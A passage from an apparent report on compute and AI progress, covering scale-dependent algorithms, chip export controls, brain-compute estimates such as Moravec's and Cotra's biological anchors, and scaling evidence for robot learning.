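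Economists estimate *r* by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Scale-dependent methods complicate this estimate, because the part of the measured efficiency growth that came from larger training runs would disappear if hardware were fixed.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and transformers to estimate how much efficiency gains depended on growth in compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold at the compute levels developers actually used, but it would have risen only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 operations. Fixing compute lengthens the doubling time from about seven months to about thirteen, so an estimate of *r* based on these figures would fall by about half.

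Davidson argued in November 2026 that scale-dependent methods count against a software explosion, but probably only a little, because he thinks AI companies compare each new model with a recent one rather than with very old methods.

In Davidson's invented example, the gain shrinks from about 3.3 times to 2.5 at a fixed scale, a fall of about a quarter on a logarithmic scale. That would lower an *r* of 1.5 to 1.1, which still allows an explosion if experiments are no obstacle, but it would lower an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9, which does not. Even a modest correction can therefore determine whether an explosion is possible if *r* is near the threshold. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data that would show how large the correction is.

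Forethought's notes also give a reason why scale-dependent methods might make an explosion more likely. Larger budgets may make it possible to find methods that nobody can find today because they show no benefit at present scales. There might be many more such methods to find in an explosion that began when training runs used 10^32 operations than in one that began at 10^27. Past rates of discovery would then be a poor guide to future rates, which could be higher or lower.

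The same notes imply that limits on compute also slow progress in algorithms, because a developer who can only do small training runs is less likely to notice such methods.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions serve as a rough natural experiment, because Chinese developers have skilled researchers and plenty of customers but less access to chips than their American rivals. If computing power is what limits AI developers, the Chinese developers should have fallen behind.

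DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, seemed to show that a shortage of computing power need not hold developers back. It was strong enough to count as a frontier model. According to Josephson, its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, made for sale in China. Two thousand such chips could finish the run in 58 days. Meta used about eleven times as many chip-hours, 30.84 million on H100s, to train Llama 3.1 405B.

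DeepSeek saved compute by using only part of the network for each token, storing less information in memory for attention, and doing much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. A shortage of chips gave its engineers a strong reason to work on such methods. The savings are evidence that engineering work can replace some compute.

The comparison with Meta exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency if, as many people in the field think, Meta's methods were inefficient. The 2.788 million hours also cover only the final training run, not the experiments by which DeepSeek found its methods. A shortage of chips would hurt research most at that experimental stage. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at large scale. He expects export controls to slow progress by making such methods harder to discover and test, but not to stop it.

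Since then, Chinese developers have stayed close behind. Most of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The lag was longer in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

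A lag of three months sounds like proof that chips hardly matter, but the frontier moves so fast that even a severe shortage translates into a short delay. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute at the frontier grows 30-fold. A developer with the same methods and only a tenth of the compute would be behind by

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 30} \approx 0.68 \text{ years}$$

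or about eight months. A hundredfold shortage would cost about 16 months. That is roughly the gap between the pretraining of DeepSeek's largest 2026 model and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If progress has really doubled in speed, the same shortages cost half as much time.

Moonshot's three-month lag is still shorter than one would expect from a tenfold shortage of computing power. One explanation is that Chinese developers could rent the best chips in data centres in other countries, even though they could not import them. The controls therefore cut their computing power by less than the sales figures suggest. To the extent that developers rented what they needed, their progress does not show how a shortage would have affected them.

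Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also shortens the lag. The company that does this benefits from compute that another company paid for. A Chinese model built this way shows that its developer could manage with fewer chips, but not that anyone could have reached the same level without the chips used to build the stronger model.

Published methods also reduce the computing power a follower needs. If one idea in 20 works, a laboratory needs about 100 tests to find five improvements. A rival that reads which five worked can check them with five tests, using a twentieth of the computing power. A chip shortage therefore hinders a company trying to lead more than it hinders one that follows. Anthropic evidently sees a risk in sharing such information, since it told METR that it had redacted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

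For these reasons, the lag is a poor measure of how much chips matter, and it mostly understates their importance. Public test scores probably understate it too, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests and the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

There is also evidence that chips alone are not enough. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the frontier. Amazon faces no export controls and is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, yet its model trails Moonshot's. Amazon may have used much less compute on Ergo than it could have, but in that case something other than a chip shortage held the model back.

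A new American rule may provide a cleaner test. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have required a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this computing power entirely.

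By Greenblatt's formula, a laboratory that keeps its researchers but loses 79% of its experiment compute makes half as much progress. Moonshot's forecast would make sense for a company that rents most of its chips abroad, but a company that wanted the rule relaxed would also have reason to make it. The dates of Moonshot's next releases will be better evidence. American efforts to stop developers from copying from stronger models are also tightening, so if Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay the loss of chips caused.

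## Comparing computers with the human brain

The human brain is the only system known to have the full range of human abilities, so several forecasters have used it to estimate how much computing power AI needs. In its simplest form, their argument is that machines will match people soon after affordable computers match the brain. This assumes that computing power is what limits AI, and it lets forecasters estimate a date when machines will match people.

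### A millionfold gap

The argument goes back to Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford University. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) compared the brain with the PDP-10, a computer that many AI researchers used at the time. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, which makes 4 × 10^13 changes per second. By a similar measure, the PDP-10 could make at most 10^7 changes per second. He also compared human vision with image-processing programs, which gave a somewhat smaller gap, and estimated that the brain was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10.

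Moravec expected that in about ten years a million dollars would buy enough computing power to close the gap. He compared AI to flight, writing that "with enough power anything will fly." Birds had shown that flight was possible, but aircraft with weak engines barely left the ground, and designers could refine the wings only after some experience with bad aeroplanes.

Moravec's supervisor John McCarthy, a founder of AI, doubted this. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could do all the visual system's work on one image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, so McCarthy argued that researchers who had the right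 method and lacked only speed could demonstrate it by waiting two days.

McCarthy was right that a slow computer can run a good program, but this test leaves out the computation needed to produce one. According to Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, ResNet-152, a much later neural network for vision, takes about 10^10 operations to classify an image and took about 10^19 to train. At a million operations per second, roughly the PDP-10's speed, it would classify an image in under three hours, given enough memory, but training it would take about 300,000 years.

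### From the retina to a date

Moravec made his best-known estimate two decades later. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. The optic nerve carries about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one part of the image, and the retina processes about ten images per second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

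$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second).

Estimates of the brain's computing power depend heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the whole brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose tenfold.

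Moravec checked his new estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate, to examine positions as fast as Deep Blue. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so he would expect a close match between Kasparov and Deep Blue.

This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The check also gives a very different answer with better software. In Hippke's simulations, a modern chess program had to be slowed to the speed of a 1994 desktop computer before its play dropped to Kasparov's level. If such a computer ran at 30 MIPS, Moravec's figure for AI researchers' machines that year, the same reasoning would put the whole brain at 900 MIPS, which is less than Moravec allowed for the retina alone.

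To estimate when human-level machines would arrive, Moravec assumed that they would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, since nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what a person can do. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes between 26 and 27 doublings, which would take until 2030 at one doubling every 18 months. Moravec believed that computing power was already doubling every year, and he predicted that home computers would reach that level before 2030.

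His evidence that ability would follow came from the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became vastly cheaper, but AI researchers' budgets shrank and more groups shared the money, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. By 1998 it had 500 MIPS, and programs had begun to read text and recognise speech. Chess programs improved throughout, because computer companies lent their best machines to the programmers. This contrast is more informative than a single rising curve, since fields progressed at different times depending on their access to hardware. But chess is also an unusually well-defined problem, which may have helped as much as the hardware.

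### Counting signals between neurons

Kurzweil instead counted connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or 200 times Moravec's figure.

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He summarised the results in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020):

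- **Mechanisms.** The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and Carlsmith thinks a neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times per second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals across synapses per second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, a computer would need 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.
- **Functions.** This is Moravec's approach. Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates motion and adapts to the light, for example. Neural networks that predict its output use 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though they may use far more than the job requires.
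- **Physical limits.** Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second.
- **Communication.** The speed at which the brain moves information around may indicate how much it computes. Carlsmith did not examine these estimates closely.

He concluded that it is more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is below 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough, and a better design than the brain's might need far less.

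Estimates of the brain's computing power range widely, from 10^13 to 10^17, because neuroscientists can't yet say which details of a neuron's behaviour matter for thought. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, computers take about 23 years to cross that range.

### The hardware arrived first

The forecasts of hardware can now be compared with real prices:

| Forecast | Operations per second | Predicted price | Actual price |
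|---|---:|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | about 10^12 | $1 million by about 1986 | about $600,000 in 2004 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | under $10,000 in 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 before 2030 | about $2,000 in 2026 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 by about 2023 | about $400,000 in 2026 |

The 2004 price comes from a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers that Moravec describes, and the 2020 price comes from Carlsmith's figures for Nvidia's V100 chip. The 2026 prices again assume $45,000 for a chip like the B300. They make the hardware look somewhat better than it is, because an AI chip's simple arithmetic is less versatile than the general instructions Moravec had in mind. Even so, his 1998 forecast looks good, and one more doubling would fulfil it, probably in about 2028.

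In 2020, about $10,000 bought a chip with the computing power of a whole human brain by Moravec's 1998 estimate, but there was no human-level AI. The most advanced language model was GPT-3, which could probably do software tasks that take a person around half a minute, if METR's trend is extended back to 2020. According to Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours.

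AI models have improved without performing more operations per word. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations per token, while DeepSeek's largest 2026 model, which is far more capable, needs 98 billion. Generating text at a person's reading speed of three or four words per second, the DeepSeek model uses about 5 × 10^11 operations per second, 1/200 of Moravec's estimate for the brain. It may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, which adds to the total, but it still uses much less computing power than the estimates for the brain. Training it took about 30 times as much compute as training GPT-3, and used better methods.

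### From running a brain to training one

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, applied the comparison to training AI models in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, three of the estimates assume a neural network that does about as many operations per second as the brain. The network's number of parameters determines how many examples it needs, and the total compute also depends on how long each example lasts. A model's prediction of the next word can be checked at once, but it might take years to tell whether a decision was good when a model is learning to run a company. Cotra called the length of an example the effective horizon and considered it the largest source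 of uncertainty.

The other estimates use different biological comparisons. Together they are known as biological anchors:

| Anchor | Median training compute, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| A human lifetime, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
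| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| All the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra reserved the last 10% of her probability for the possibility that all the anchors were too low. To project when training would become affordable, she expected algorithmic efficiency to double every two to three years, the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and spending to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She estimated a chance of about 8% that a transformative model would be affordable to train before 2030, with a median date of about 2050.

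Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040. She explained that her starting figure for operations per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. She had also lowered the level of capability she required, because a model that automated AI research could soon produce models that automated the rest of science. She now gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036.

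Cotra's biggest error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year, where she had expected 1.3-fold. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, and had warned that she had thought about this input least. Altogether, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

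GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so in 2020 the anchor with the most weight was 11 orders of magnitude higher. Training compute would take about 20 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, and 11 years at 10.7-fold. With the corrected growth rates, a later version of the model by Tom Davidson gives a date of 2030.

Only the lifetime anchor, the lowest one, has been properly tested. Training GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations. If training efficiency has improved threefold a year since 2020, the same result would have taken about 7 × 10^29 operations with 2020 methods. If it has improved sixfold a year, the figure is about 4 × 10^31. Both figures are well above the lifetime anchor and below all the others. No AI has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the computation a brain does in a lifetime was not enough to train an AI that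 could, as Cotra expected.

### Were the anchors tied to anything?

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats Bio Anchors as a good model with one bad input. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, argues that the anchors never had a real connection to AI. The evolution anchor, for example, consists mostly of computation by nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems reveal little about how to build an intelligent machine. The reply argues that averaging several such guesses hides the fact that none of them is sound. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner.

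The criticism of the anchors is fair, but exponential growth limits how much their errors shift the forecast date. The highest anchor is 10^13 times the lowest, a gap that growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover in about 13 years. If growth continues, a forecaster can therefore be very wrong about the brain and still name roughly the right decade. For the same reason, a roughly correct date is poor evidence for the brain estimate behind it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

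Forecasters now have a better measure than comparisons with the brain, which is the length of tasks that AI can already do. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that uses this measure to estimate the compute needed to automate programming. Cotra now reasons in a similar way. In early 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

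### Cheap hardware and the search for methods

McCarthy's objection applies to every version of the argument, because no number of operations per second is enough without a method. Moravec's 1976 answer was that more processing power would let researchers compare competing schemes by experiment and use the results to find improvements. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

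The evolution anchor takes this answer to its extreme, because evolution produced the brain by trial and error, without any understanding. It seems to set an upper limit on the compute needed, since a developer with that much could repeat the search. Lin objects in *Biological Anchors external review* that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer could search efficiently. Evolution also tested its designs in real bodies across a whole planet, and a count of operations in nervous systems leaves out the computation needed to simulate those bodies and their environment.

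Moravec's answer is more convincing for ordinary research, in which people choose what to try. According to Epoch AI, many of the designs behind modern neural networks are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. Nobody could have found this out earlier, because training ResNet-152, for example, would have taken more than 600 years on one of the 500-MIPS machines of 1998. A single V100 at its peak speed could do it in 28 hours, so by 2020 a researcher with one $10,000 chip could test a new design and start another the next day.

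## Whether computing power makes robots capable

Moravec made his brain estimates with robots in mind. The computer that runs a robot has to be fast enough to respond to the world in time, and developers also need computing power to train the robot's programs.

### What a robot has to compute

To pick up a mug, a robot works out from camera images where the mug is (perception), chooses a grip and a path for its arm (planning), and sends currents to its motors to keep the arm on that path (control). These jobs run at different speeds:

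| Job | Typical rate |
|---|---:|
| Controlling each motor | about 1,000 times per second |
| Balancing and moving the limbs | 50 to 500 times per second |
| Interpreting camera images | 10 to 60 times per second |
| Choosing what to do next | once every few seconds |

Physics sets the faster rates. Suppose a humanoid robot's centre of mass is at height *h* above its ankles, and it starts to lean by a small angle θ₀. If its motors do nothing, the lean after *t* seconds is

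$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With *h* at one metre, a lean of one degree is still only 1.05 degrees after a tenth of a second, but it exceeds 11 degrees after a full second. A robot that corrected its balance once a second would fall over. Choosing which dish to pick up next can wait, so a distant data centre can do that.

A robot's onboard computer shares a battery with its motors. The Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, runs for about two hours on roughly 0.4 kilowatt-hours, an average draw of about 200 watts. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots released in 2025, draws up to 130 watts, which would shorten the G1's running time to about 75 minutes. A B300 data-centre chip draws about 1,400 watts and would empty the battery in about 15 minutes. It would also release as much heat inside the robot's body as a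 small electric heater.

Memory is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. Thor can read about 273 billion bytes per second from its memory, and each forward pass of a neural network requires reading all its active weights. At one byte per parameter, a network with 7 billion parameters can therefore make at most 39 passes per second. DeepSeek's largest 2026 model needs about 12 times as much memory as Thor has.

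Developers get around this by having a large network plan a short sequence of movements in one pass, or by pairing it with a small, fast one. In Helix, which the robot company Figure announced in 2025, a network with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instructions seven to nine times per second. A second network, with 80 million parameters, turns the first one's output into movements 200 times per second. SiliconANGLE reports that Google DeepMind also makes a version of its robot model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, that runs on a humanoid's own computer.

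### Moravec's paradox and his four generations

In the 1980s Moravec and other researchers noticed that computers did well at things people find hard, such as chess and algebra, and badly at things a one-year-old can do, such as recognising a toy and picking it up. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the brain has elaborate machinery that does both without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are not very good at it and find it hard.

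If he was right, a robot needs far more computation to clear a table than to play chess. In his book *Robot* (1999), Moravec turned this into a timetable for general-purpose robots:

| Generation | Expected | Computing power (MIPS) | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| First | 2010 | 3,000 | lizard | moves around and handles objects in ordinary surroundings |
| Second | 2020 | 100,000 | mouse | learns from success and failure |
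| Third | 2030 | 3 million | monkey | rehearses actions in a model of the world |
| Fourth | 2040 | 100 million | human | reasons |

The computers arrived early. A good desktop processor of 2010 was more than ten times as fast as Moravec's first generation required. Thor does about 10^15 operations per second, ten times his figure for a human brain, and it appeared 15 years before the date he gave for the fourth generation. (Its operations use very imprecise numbers, so the comparison flatters it.)

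Robots arrived later than Moravec expected. The best-known general-purpose robot of 2010, the PR2, cost $400,000 and took about 25 minutes to fold a towel. The robots that sold in large numbers, such as Roomba vacuum cleaners, did one job with very little computing power. Abilities also came in a different order than he expected. Robots had learned to walk by trial and error by about 2020, roughly when he expected that kind of learning. But language models now reason well enough to prove famous theorems, while robots still struggle with housework.

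Moravec's paradox described the order of progress better than his timetable did. The timetable, like his comparison of computers with brains, did not account for the training compute and the practice or examples that a robot needs to learn a skill.

### Practice in simulation

Developers can use computing power to give robots practice in simulation. A physics program calculates the forces on every part of a virtual robot, moves each part accordingly and repeats this hundreds of times per simulated second. A neural network controls the robot and is trained through reinforcement learning, with rewards for, say, walking forward without falling. A graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots at once, so a network can get a year of practice in under an hour.

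No simulation matches the real world exactly, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. Developers therefore vary friction, weights and delays at random during training. A network that can keep a robot walking under all these conditions has a good chance of doing so on a real floor, because the real floor is just one more variation. HOVER, an Nvidia network that controls a humanoid's whole body, moved from simulation to a real robot without further training, according to *Simulation and Human Mocap*.

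Training in simulation works best for walking, because a robot's body is rigid and its maker knows its dimensions. Handling objects is harder to simulate. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience, whereas a person learns to do this in minutes. The real hand completed 60% of moderately difficult sequences and 20% of the hardest ones. Cloth, liquids and plastic bags are harder still to simulate, because tiny differences in friction or stiffness can change the outcome.

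### Models that output movements

Developers can also start with a model that has already learned from text and images. For RT-2 (2023), Google DeepMind divided each direction of a robot arm's movement into 256 steps and gave each step a token, so the model could output movements in the same way as words. The company trained it on a mixture of web data and recordings of robots. In situations its robot training had not covered, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for a predecessor without the web training. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran in a data centre and could output only one to three movements per second.

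Such a system is called a vision-language-action (VLA) model. It lets robots benefit somewhat from the enormous amounts of compute that developers have used to train models on language and images. The company Physical Intelligence made a related argument for its robot model, π0, in 2024. It said that general language models had replaced specialised language programs even at the tasks those programs were built for, and it expected the same to happen with robots.

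*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model so far. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026). One model kept track of the job and another moved the arms and hands.

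Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, so the precision of the 96% figure is unknown. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate would run from about 80% to nearly 100%. With 1,000 attempts at the same success rate, it would run from about 95% to 97%. Even a true success rate of 96% may be too low for a factory. If the figure applies to each part and a robot handles 100 parts an hour, someone would have to correct about four mistakes an hour.

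The laboratory results were more uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate for closing a toolbox rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%, and for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. Across more than 200 tasks, success rates rose by 30% to 100% in relative terms, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. Without figures for training compute, we can't tell how much of these large gains came from computation.

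### Language models at the controls

General language models can also control a robot by writing code and calling simpler control programs, without any special output for movements. In early tests, researchers at Anthropic found that the models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the robot.

新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October 2026 simulation test in which the leading language models beat a specialised robot model at following instructions and understanding space, but did worse at handling objects. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after the testers told it to hold the handles. When the testers took away feedback about how far each movement had missed its target, the average number of planning decisions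 rose from 17 to 36.

By late November, language models had improved considerably. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 in ten tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

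Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four of the ten tasks: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor and walking to a goal. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Across all the models, robots put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The pattern fits Moravec's paradox well, except that walking now belongs with the easy tasks.

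Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot tests into one rating. Astra and Fable 5.2 rank first and second, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. For two years, the leading system's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. The faster rate depends heavily on Astra and Fable 5.2, which came out eight days apart and together multiplied the odds by about five. The total increase over three months was a little over ninefold.

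On real robots, the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, taking about 30 minutes for each completed task. Each attempt cost about $12 in computation, but because most attempts failed, the cost per completed task was $115. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, projects that if progress continues at the recent pace, the best system could complete nine in ten of these tasks within a year, for about $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would complete about a quarter.

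These results are some of the best evidence that computation used for other purposes also makes robots more capable. Among 21 language models, those that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, had become better at robotics without a concerted effort to improve that skill.

General ability does not explain the latest jump, though. Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, or about nine times the odds. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at coding than its predecessor but gained only 70 points at controlling robots. Playground thinks some developers have started training models specifically for robots. If so, the newest gains come partly from data and training on robot tasks, and extra compute spent on text alone would not have produced them.

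### Scaling laws for robots

Researchers have looked for a direct link between robots' performance and the resources spent on training them. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments that varied data, model size or compute. (Neil Thompson also led the study of chess, weather and oil.) For each experiment with at least three data points, they fitted the error rate, the percentage of attempts that failed, to a power law. For data *D*, the formula is

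$$\text{error}(D) = \left(\frac{A}{D}\right)^{\alpha} + E$$

where *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The typical exponents imply that halving the avoidable error takes 24 times as much data, 56 times as many parameters or 736 times as much compute.

The compute figure is much weaker than the other two because it comes from a single paper. That paper varied how many times a model went through the same training data, so it measured the benefit of repetition. A developer who spent 736 times as much on a larger model and new data might do far better. Sartor and Thompson also left out the 13% of experiments whose exponents fell outside the range they expected, including any in which more resources made results worse.

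Even the data figure implies that a reliable robot would need far more data. In a typical experiment, the best success rate was about 70%. Raising that to 99% means cutting the error by a factor of 30, which at the typical exponent takes about six million times as much data, even if *E* is zero. At the average exponents, halving the error takes about six times as much data for tasks the robot has seen and 88 times as much for new ones.

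The content of training data may matter more than its quantity. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Fanqi Lin and colleagues (2024) had people use a hand-held gripper to demonstrate tasks, such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat, in many real places. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and tested the resulting networks on a robot over 15,000 times, always with new objects or in new surroundings.

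The robot's shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law in the number of different objects and places used in training. The exponents were between 0.45 and 0.84, so halving the shortfall took only 2.3 to 4.7 times as many objects and places. Extra demonstrations with the same objects in the same places soon stopped helping. With 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, the robot succeeded about 90% of the time in places it had never seen. Four people could collect that much data for two tasks in one afternoon.

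Lin and colleagues also varied the sizes of the network's two parts. The part that interprets images had already learned from a very large collection of pictures. Enlarging it raised the score for pouring water from 0.66 to 0.90 out of 1, but a version without this earlier training, which started from random weights, scored 0.03. Enlarging the part that generates movements did not help. In this experiment, then, computing power improved the robot mainly by improving its vision, for which a large supply of data already existed.

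### Half a million hours

The largest test of scaling comes from the robotics company Generalist. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes models, announced in November 2025, that were trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. Error in predicting the next movement fell as a power of the amount of data. Models with seven billion parameters kept improving, while those with one billion stopped early and could not make use of the extra hours. More data and more compute were therefore complements.

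Generalist links this stall to Moravec's paradox, since researchers had seen a similar one in language models with only about ten million parameters. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks are so different, but it suggests that physical skills may need larger networks before more data helps.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with more than half a million hours of data. The recordings came from cheap devices that people wore while doing ordinary tasks, so pretraining included no data from robots at all. For each new job, the model then needed about one hour of data from the robot. Generalist gives these success rates:

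| Job | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns is good evidence that pretraining helps, because the model without it was otherwise a version of GEN-0. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because Generalist increased data and compute but also changed its training methods and let the model learn from its own attempts. The company chose which jobs to publish and acknowledges that other jobs did not reach 99%.

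Generalist also disputes the idea that robot models should be built on models pretrained on language and images. About 99% of GEN-1's parameters began with random weights, and Generalist's *beyond world models* (2026) argues that training from scratch works better once a developer has enough data and compute. Lin and colleagues found that pretraining worked better with a few thousand demonstrations. Both can be right, since pretraining helps most when a developer has little data of its own.

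### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap", which is roughly how long a person would need to read all the text used to train a large language model. A similar calculation for DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, gives nearly 200,000 years of reading at 240 words a minute without sleep. By comparison, GEN-1's half a million hours of data amount to 57 years.

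Goldberg's comparison assumes that an hour of reading teaches as much as an hour of movement, which nobody has shown. An hour of handling objects may teach a robot more than an hour of text teaches a language model, or much less if the robot just folds the same shirt repeatedly. Robots can also learn some things, such as what a dishwasher is, from text and images instead of movement. The gap is a useful measure of how little movement data exists, but not of how much a robot needs.

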